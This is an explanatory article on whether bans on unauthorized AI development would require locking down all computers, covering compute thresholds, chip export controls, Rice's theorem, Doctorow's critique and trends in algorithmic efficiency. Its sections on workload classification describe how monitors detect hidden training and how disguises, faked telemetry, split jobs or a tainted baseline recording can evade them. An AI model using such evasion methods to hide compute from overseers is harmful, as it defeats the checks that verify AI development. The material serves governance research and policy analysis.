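# Restricting general-purpose computing to prevent unauthorized AI development

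## What a ban on independent AI would have to control

Building a leading artificial intelligence (AI) model takes a large amount of computing power, or *compute*. It requires thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. A government or group of governments can therefore try to stop others from building such models by controlling the hardware. Taken far enough, that policy becomes a ban on *independent AI*, meaning AI that people develop or run without permission from whoever imposes the ban.

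Most of the chips that matter for AI development are now in large data centers, so a ban could exempt laptops and phones. But researchers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result, so a limit that covers only data centers this year would later have to cover smaller machines to stay effective. Critics argue that the limit would keep expanding until it required a lock on every computer. Many supporters of compute controls want to exempt small machines altogether.

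### Computers, chips and models

A *general-purpose computer* can run any program its owner loads, within the limits of its speed and memory. A laptop used for taxes can also edit a film or train an AI model, though it would train a large one very slowly.

AI researchers measure computation in *FLOP*. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total FLOP for a job is easy to confuse with the FLOP that a chip performs each second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. An ordinary laptop performs roughly 10¹² (a trillion) FLOP/s. Training a leading AI model takes roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, so the laptop would need about three million years to do it.

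Developers close that gap with *graphics processing units* (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Chipmakers designed them to draw images, and around 2010 to 2012 AI researchers began using them to train models. The H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One H100 would still need about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but 20,000 of them working together at full speed would need two months. The GPUs that Nvidia sells for home computers do the same kind of arithmetic but generally have less memory and slower links between chips.

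*Training* creates or changes a model. Software runs the model over an enormous quantity of text or other data and adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that make it up, to improve its predictions. As of July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Very capable models can take much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the AI company Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less.

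*Inference* means running the finished model to get an answer, and it needs far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. A company with millions of customers needs thousands of chips for inference because it runs many copies of the model at once, but a single user needs only one copy.

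That copy is a file, and developers of *open-weight models* publish the weights for anyone to download. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. So enforcing a ban on training means watching a modest number of very large sites, whereas enforcing a ban on *running* an existing model means finding anyone with a copy and a few GPUs.

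### Why regulators pick chips

AI development takes data, algorithms, compute, and people who know how to combine them. A government could try to restrict any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, et al., 2024) singles out compute because it can be detected, measured, and withheld from particular users.

*Detectable* means that an outsider can tell the computing hardware is there. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes use. The largest data centers cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power allocation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limits. An owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who finds the building still does not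 know which models the chips are running.

Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. A chip also has finite capacity, so one person's use leaves less for others. Published ideas and data have neither property. A reader can copy a paper at almost no cost, and the copies remain if the original is taken down. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

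*Quantifiable* is the simplest of the three. An inspector can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with neighboring chips. Talent has no comparable measure, and citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher can do. Civil liberties also limit how far a state may control what researchers think about and whom they work with.

Compute can be measured, so lawmakers can set a *compute threshold*, a legal cutoff stated in total FLOP for a training run or in chips held in one place. The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on general models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. A ban would use the same kind of threshold to set a maximum, which neither of these rules did.

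The supply chain also helps the regulator because it is concentrated. A single manufacturer makes most of the most advanced AI chips, and only a handful of firms can supply the equipment to make them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Nearly all of this applies to large installations, though. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-center chips, and they recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing from controls. The speed of a gaming PC in a bedroom can be measured, but satellites can't detect the machine, and it is hard to stop its owner from using it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that as a given AI capability comes to require less power and money, the computing hardware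 becomes harder to detect and harder to keep from people.

### A halt and a monopoly

Some people who want to control AI chips fear the technology itself and propose a *halt* until someone knows how to build AI safely. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a halt based on the institute's draft treaty. States would prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP and move every sizable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure that only monitored sites received them. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, such as work on training with less compute, and let other states verify their compliance with all these measures. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

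Milder versions of the idea have support inside the AI companies. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed (Fortune, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a scheme from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each lab would adopt common limits, based partly on how well its models predict text, and would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. These limits would bind only the labs that adopt them, while a ban on independent AI would also have to bind everyone else.

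A *monopoly* instead lets a state, a coalition or a favored company keep building AI while permanently denying the technology to rivals. The US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are a partial example of this denial. Heim and colleagues describe them as aimed at undercutting Chinese access to leading-edge AI. But the controls fall well short of a monopoly, because they left American firms free to compete with one another and did not stop China from making its own chips.

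Barnett observes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A monopolist would need most of it too: a register of chips, control of the chip factories, monitors in the data centers, and a way to find and punish people who hide hardware.

A temporary halt and a permanent monopoly differ in how long the ban lasts and who is exempt. A halt is meant to end, even if nobody can name the date, while a monopoly has to hold indefinitely against ever cheaper methods. Under Barnett's plan, the states that impose the limit also obey it and submit to verification by their rivals, whereas a monopolist exempts itself. This distinction is less clear if a halt makes an exception for one supervised project, because its members then have what everyone else is forbidden to build.

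The purpose of the ban also affects how capable an outsider's model may be. A government that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate weaker models elsewhere, and can let them get better as its own improve. A government that fears a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, has to prevent that ability however capable the leading models become. Heim and colleagues make this distinction between relative and absolute capabilities when they consider how badly cheaper methods would undermine compute controls.

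Governments already restrict access to the most capable models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls on June 30 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, treats the government's wider framework for such models as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the possibility that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested.

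### The escalation argument

The claim that a ban on independent AI must in time extend to all computers is the *escalation argument*. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. The power that imposes the ban must prevent independent AI above some level of capability.
2. The compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.
3. Enforcement must reach every machine that can supply that much compute.
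4. Ordinary devices, such as laptops and phones, will eventually be such machines.
5. Nobody can make a general-purpose computer refuse AI programs and nothing else.
6. So the ban must end by locking down all computers, which will then run only software that someone other than the owner has approved.

Step 1 states a goal that fits either a halt or a monopoly. Steps 2 and 4 are forecasts, and measurements of past progress provide some evidence about them. Step 3 depends on how many leaks a ban can tolerate. If one dangerous model anywhere would be a catastrophe, it can tolerate almost none, but a power that only wants to keep its lead could tolerate a few. Step 5 is a claim about what computers are, which the writer Cory Doctorow also makes in his critique of copyright locks.

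The "must" in the conclusion means that the ban would stop working without a general lockdown. It leaves open whether any government would go through with one. Barnett shares much of the critics' view of the trend, and expects controls on compute to become infeasible at some point if methods go on improving unchecked, for example once a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. But Barnett takes this as a reason to act early and to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. backslashN, reacting to Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, had the more immediate worry that unmonitored compute might soon become dangerous, or might already have done so.

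The ban would have to cover ordinary devices if they became powerful enough, or training methods efficient enough, for owners to train forbidden models at home. It would also have to cover devices that could run a forbidden model trained in a data center if the model's weights leaked. Inference needs so few chips that this could happen before home training becomes possible. Barnett therefore warns that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it.

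## Why no computer can run every program except forbidden ones

Step 5 of the escalation argument is that nobody can build a general-purpose computer that blocks AI programs and runs everything else. Mathematicians proved a strong version of this decades ago. But the proof concerns perfect blocking, and a government might settle for a filter that makes some mistakes, or for computers that run AI programs too slowly to be useful.

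### One machine that can imitate the others

In a 1936 paper, Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. One table might make the machine add numbers, and another might make it sort a list. Turing also found a way to write any such table as a number. In *On Turing machines*, Paulson (2022) counts this among the fundamental contributions of Turing's paper.

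Once a table is a number, another machine can read it. Turing's *universal machine* starts with some other machine's table on its tape and carries it out step by step. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces the passage in which Turing introduces it as a single machine that can "compute any computable sequence".

Laptops and phones are universal machines with finite memory. Given enough memory and time, a phone could run any program that a supercomputer can, though it might take thousands of years.

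Universality makes it hard to remove an ability from a computer by removing a part. A processor with no multiplication instruction can still multiply by adding repeatedly. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip, has special units for matrix arithmetic that reach 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while its ordinary cores reach 19.5 trillion on 32-bit numbers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Without the special units, an owner could still train a model on the ordinary cores, though it could take up to about 16 times as long.

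### The arithmetic of training

A neural network stores its weights in grids of numbers called matrices. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers *x* and computes a new list *y*, where each entry is a weighted sum:

*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

The network then applies a simple function to each entry and passes the results to the next layer. When it handles many inputs at once, it computes each layer's sums by multiplying one matrix by another.

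In training, the software compares the network's output with the desired output and works backward through the layers. Each layer needs two more matrix multiplications, one to calculate how to correct its weights and one to pass the error to the layer before it. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, an *optimizer update* applies the corrections to the weights.

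*EnergAIzer* (2026), a tool for estimating how much power GPUs draw, divides the running time of AI programs into work resembling matrix multiplication, reductions (such as adding up a list) and elementwise operations (such as doubling every number in a list). None of these operations is unique to AI. A graphics program rotates a scene by multiplying the coordinates of each point by a small matrix. Weather models divide the air into cells and solve equations that link each cell to its neighbors, and engineers model the steel in a bridge the same way. Both require multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* (Wuebbling, 2021), an Nvidia announcement, lists weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning among the uses people have found for the company's programmable GPUs.

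A chip that blocked matrix multiplication would block much of what people buy GPUs for. To block only the forbidden uses, it would have to classify whole programs.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result, known as *Rice's theorem*, concerns a program's behavior, meaning the answer it gives to each input. Checking a program's text for a word such as "train" is easy, but a programmer can avoid that check by choosing another word.

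The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. (Paulson notes that Turing's 1936 paper contains a close relative of this problem, but "not exactly" the problem itself.) Suppose a program H solved the halting problem for every program and input. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, D would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

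Now suppose that a checker C could always tell whether a program trains a neural network. Take any program P and input *x*, and write a new program Q with two instructions:

1. Run P on *x* and ignore the result.
2. Train a neural network on the data that the user supplies.

If P halts on *x*, Q goes on to train a network. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second instruction. So C's verdict on Q would reveal whether P halts, and C would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same trick works for other properties of what a program computes. (If a program that never produces anything already has the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it in the second instruction.)

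The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A filter can still be useful if it is right often enough. The same limit applies to antivirus software, which people still use. A cautious filter could block every program it couldn't confirm was harmless, but it would then block many harmless ones too. The theorem doesn't determine how many mistakes a filter must make. However, people who want to evade a ban will write programs to exploit the filter's weak spots, so its error rate on ordinary software would be a poor guide to how well it enforces the ban.

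Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to rules about how much work a program does, such as compute thresholds. No method can predict whether every program will finish, but anyone can run a program with a counter and stop it after 10²⁰ operations.

### Doctorow's argument

The best-known argument against trying to build such a computer is *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk by the science fiction writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. It begins with attempts to enforce copyright in the floppy-disk era, when software companies added deliberate defects to their disks or made buyers plug in a special device. These measures inconvenienced honest customers, while programmers removed the checks and shared working copies. A 1996 treaty then led to laws against extracting the secrets of such locks or telling others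 how to do it. Doctorow compares this to the nursery rhyme in which an old lady swallows a spider to catch a fly and a bird to catch the spider, because each failed rule led to another meant to support it.

Doctorow argues that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that can execute every program "except the naughty ones" (Williamson, 2012, *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*). He finds it understandable that lawmakers ask for one, because they are using a rule of thumb that works for most technologies. Nobody would ask for a wheel that is useless to bank robbers, because a wheel is too simple and too general. But a legislator can ban hands-free phones from cars, and the result is still a car. If software is seen as a feature of a computer, asking for a computer that can't run spreadsheets seems just as reasonable.

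In the talk, Doctorow predicts that the dispute over copyright was only a minor early fight, and that people with more serious grievances will make the same request. He mentions 3D printers, self-driving cars, machines that make organisms, and radios that new software could turn into a hazard for air traffic control. He expects some of the programs to frighten even him.

Doctorow argues that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except forbidden ones, so people who want one will get an ordinary computer plus software that acts against its owner. An "appliance" such as a game console can still run every program, but its maker has added some mixture of hidden software, monitoring and approval checks so that the owner can't see what is running, stop it or install something else. Doctorow calls this "a fully functional computer with spyware on it". In one of his examples, Sony put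 hidden software on six million music CDs. The software detected attempts to read the sound files, shut down the programs responsible and hid itself from the owner.

The technical claim is correct if the goal is a computer that refuses every forbidden program. Doctorow went further in *Dead canary in the coalmine*, the announcement for another talk, and called the generality of computers "an iron law of nature". But that law covers what a computer can do given enough time. Copying a song or running a spreadsheet takes so little computing that slowing the machine would barely hinder it, whereas a laptop that would need millions of years to train a frontier model cannot train one in practice. AI training is therefore unusually easy to restrict for as long as it takes this much computing, though running a finished model is much harder to restrict.

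Doctorow's prediction has come only partly true for AI. Many supporters of compute controls would not restrict small machines. But some engineers are working on chips that would be good at everything except AI, which is close to what he expected people to ask for.

The talk uses "spyware" for two different kinds of software. Software that watches what a program does, and reports it or shuts it down, fits the term. A check that only refuses unapproved programs need not watch or report anything, and its maker could publish the code. Owners can't switch off either kind, and this does follow from the goal, because a ban that owners could switch off would bind only people willing to follow it.

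### Approved lists and physical limits

A regulator who gives up on judging programs by what they do has two main alternatives. With an *approved list*, the device runs only programs that carry a valid digital signature, as many phones already do. The device doesn't need to determine what a program does, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

Many useful programs run other programs. Web browsers run code from websites, spreadsheets run formulas and macros, and a programming language such as Python runs whatever the user types. An approved program of this kind is a universal machine, so its user can type in a matrix multiplication. A strict list of approved programs would have to exclude these tools or confine them, and anyone who wanted to write software would need permission. That might be tolerable in a data center that does a few known jobs, but on a student's laptop it would rule out learning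 to program in the ordinary way.

The other option is to limit speed, memory or the links between chips, whatever program is running. The links matter because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, while a video game usually needs only one. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips with both high processing speed and fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the same as the restricted chips, but with slower links and, in the H800's case, less speed on high-precision arithmetic.

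A year later the department dropped the test for link speed, because it believed that chips with slower links were nearly as good for training. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the department instead looked at a chip's total speed on dense matrices, its speed per square millimeter, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centers. The new rule also covered the fastest gaming cards, and exporting an RTX 4090 to China now required an expedited license. Critics of the escalation argument can answer that the rule restricted sales and put no lock on anyone's computer, but it had still taken only a year for a rule about data-center chips to reach a consumer product.

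Chip limits also tend to miss some of the AI development they are meant to prevent. Gupta (2024) describes a large language model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the US rules, and calls the approach "whack-a-mole". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a newer US rule limits processing speed and memory bandwidth, and also caps how many chips of each type may go to China. Regulators apparently added the cap because limiting each chip doesn't stop people from buying more of them.

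Chip limits that target AI more precisely may be possible. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) found that a chip's raw speed predicts its AI performance poorly, and that including other design features makes the prediction far better. They argue that a rule based on such features could produce gaming chips that are inherently bad at AI. They also show that designers could optimize a compliant chip under the existing rules to generate text 27% faster than a restricted baseline, which is why designers would resist the change.

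*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes how a chip could slow AI on command. In simulations of an A100, cutting the shared on-chip memory to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of an answer. Making that memory eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of an answer instead. The added circuitry would be tiny. The simulations covered AI workloads, but other programs that use memory in similar ways would probably slow down too. A separate system would also have to detect misuse and send the command.

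The reply to Doctorow is correct for a chip that is built to be slow. Such a chip needs no hidden software, and its owner can inspect every program on it, but the limit slows weather models as well as AI. A limit that applies only when someone runs AI would not slow weather models, but it would require something to monitor what the chip is doing.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to slow one kind of program on its consumer GPUs, cryptocurrency *mining*, which earns new coins by doing repetitive calculations. Miners of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to reach gamers. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in separating the two groups, since it had just launched a product for miners. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) puts revenue from sales specifically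 for mining at $150 million for the first quarter of that year.

The limiter first appeared in February 2021 on the GeForce RTX 3060. It halved the card's mining speed when it detected Ethereum mining, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new LHR GPUs will put 'more GeForce cards at better prices'*. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia's public relations director, Bryan Del Rizzo, said the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) worked together to prevent the limiter's removal.

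By May the first version of the limiter had proved weak, as HEXUS reported, and an error by Nvidia had undermined it. Late that month the company began shipping new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards with a limiter, labeled "Lite Hash Rate". Cards that people already owned kept their full speed. PCWorld warned readers not to expect miracles, partly because the limiter applied only to Ethereum mining. In September 2022, about nineteen months after the limiter's debut, Ethereum switched to a system without mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

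Nvidia had several advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It designed the chip and wrote the driver. The mining program it wanted to slow performed one fixed, published calculation, whereas AI developers can rearrange a training run in many ways. Nvidia could also tolerate more evasion than a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe, since it only wanted to make its cards less attractive to miners.

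### Telling training from other work

Since 2025, researchers have made progress on the detection half of the problem, which they call *workload classification*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for distinguishing AI from other computing work, or one stage of a model's life cycle from another. Most methods rely on physical traces and don't require inspecting the program.

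Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across nine types of GPU, including a laptop model, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Training is easier to detect because its backward pass makes it use about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise. When the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and used a disguise that was new to it, detection fell to between 43% and 87%.

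These readings come from the monitored machine, whose owner could fake them unless the hardware prevented it. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping an external sensor around a GPU's power cables. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it hadn't encountered. The most effective disguise for training cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but adding a test for the brief dip in power at each optimizer update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. All the tests used a single H200, a data-center chip.

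An inspector might be able to monitor only the power supply of a whole building. Training makes thousands of chips calculate and then communicate in step, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Runs using the best disguise escaped detection during a full day of monitoring in 13% of cases, but that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed in a small training experiment. Because the method detects rhythm, other repetitive programs can also trigger it, including some ordinary inference.

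Power is a much poorer guide to the amount of computing, which is what a compute threshold limits. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work under controlled conditions, the figure might fall to about 6%.

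Network traffic is another clue to what a computer is running, but it can be hard to interpret. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sketch a system of taps that would record random samples of the data moving between servers, but encryption could make the samples unreadable. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that chips within a server communicate heavily in both training and inference, so this traffic may not show which one is running. They also give little weight to the number of chips a job uses, because a country could split a large job into small ones that look innocent.

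*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applies the idea of an approved list to power readings. The inspector records a GPU's power use while it does permitted work, then treats any different reading as suspicious, so the method needs no examples of cheating. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method works only if the GPU does nothing but permitted work during the recording. An operator who secretly trained a model during that time could prevent the monitor from detecting training later, without causing any alarms.

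This approach suits a data center that promises to run only inference, because its list of tasks is short. A home computer has no such list, since its owner may install new software at any time. False alarms would also be a bigger problem with home computers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training samples. If ten million home computers each produced one non-training sample, that rate would mean about 300,000 false alarms, more than any inspectorate could visit.

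*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as developers get more out of computing at the inference stage. If a ban also covers running a forbidden model, detecting training isn't enough to enforce it. A permitted model and a forbidden one with the same design perform the same multiplications on different numbers, and none of these classifiers is designed to tell them apart.

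## How fast the computing power needed for capable AI is falling

A ban on independent AI has to keep up with declines in both the computing power needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run one. Training a leading model is still far beyond any home computer, but by 2025 a gaming PC could run models that matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests.

### Measuring progress in training

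*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. If one model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level and a model released a year later needs 2 × 10²³, progress that year was fivefold. The name is slightly misleading because the figure usually includes gains from better training data.

The most direct way to estimate progress is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through them. Few companies publish their training compute, so the line may be based on only a handful of models. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of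 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, fits a statistical model to hundreds of AI systems from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the required compute fell by a factor of about 3 each year. This figure covers only *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now accepts that this assumption is false, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate of training efficiency could be as much as nine times slower.

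Long-run estimates also need a consistent measure of ability, which is hard to find because models soon score close to 100% on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 tests on a single scale with this formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, then related each model's capability to its training compute *F*:

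*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

*k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). For leading models, Δ*b* was 0.297 and *k* was 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 in a year.

That figure is much less certain than the algebra makes it look. Estimating *k* required models of different sizes that shared one training recipe, and only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. These gave factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 (no progress) to 50.

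*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 study by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate. For each of a series of ability levels, Scher drew a line through the most compute-efficient models. A weighted average of the slopes implied that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 60 a year, but the median was 16. Epoch AI reports that Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

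Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that somebody else has already reached. This may be faster than progress at the frontier, because these developers know the ability is possible and can train on the earlier model's answers. The catch-up rate is the relevant rate for a ban on independent AI as long as outsiders can learn from a stronger model. But the measured rate probably overstates progress somewhat, because developers also get better at tuning their models to the tests.

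Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The requirement has probably been falling several times over each year, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact number.

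### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small computer as in a large data center. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with a small *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

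Most of the modern components each saved less than half the compute. Together, the components and the switch from the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Including other papers' estimates for better data and two other improvements brought the total to about 76 times. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023.

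To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training compute in 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. In 2022, researchers also corrected an earlier rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text, which reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted reduced it by a factor of only 2.6.

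The three factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the new design and the corrected rule account for 88% of the total. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

An ordinary laptop performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in under three hours. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about ten days, and at that scale the full factor of 3,360 applies. Scale dependence therefore gives some reason to leave laptops unrestricted, but much less reason to do the same for a small cluster of data-center chips.

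The finding also has an implication that favors supporters of a ban. A developer can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. After that, the measured gain from the switch grows only because developers keep using more compute. Someone who already had an early transformer in 2017 and a fixed budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have gained a factor of about 10 by 2023 (3.7 × 2.6), or roughly 1.5 a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulation, could therefore slow algorithmic progress itself. If they are right, an effective ban would weaken step 2 of the escalation argument, because the compute requirement would fall more slowly than it does now.

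This result calls for caution because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and Epoch AI objects to the study's extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out better data and everything after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length. Ho points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Better data might help a small developer as much as a large one.

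*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. This is a factor of about 2.5 a year. Training time can fall because of faster code as well as better algorithms, and faster code may not reduce the number of operations. Such savings would somewhat weaken a limit on the number of chips, but not a limit on FLOP.

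### Sixteen chips for two years

A small cluster shows what these rates mean for a compute threshold. Take sixteen H100s, a size that appears as a limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers (a format called FP8), twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. If the chips do useful work at half their maximum speed, the cluster performs:

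16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, it needs 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size used for leading models, would take about 200 years.

Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor *g* each year. A job that now takes two years will take about a week once the requirement has fallen by a factor of 100. The number of years until then is:

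*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*)

For the 200-year job, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes twice as long.

| Source of the estimate | *g* | Years until a 2-year job takes a week | Years until a 200-year job takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, on Gundlach's small runs | 1.5 | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
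| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
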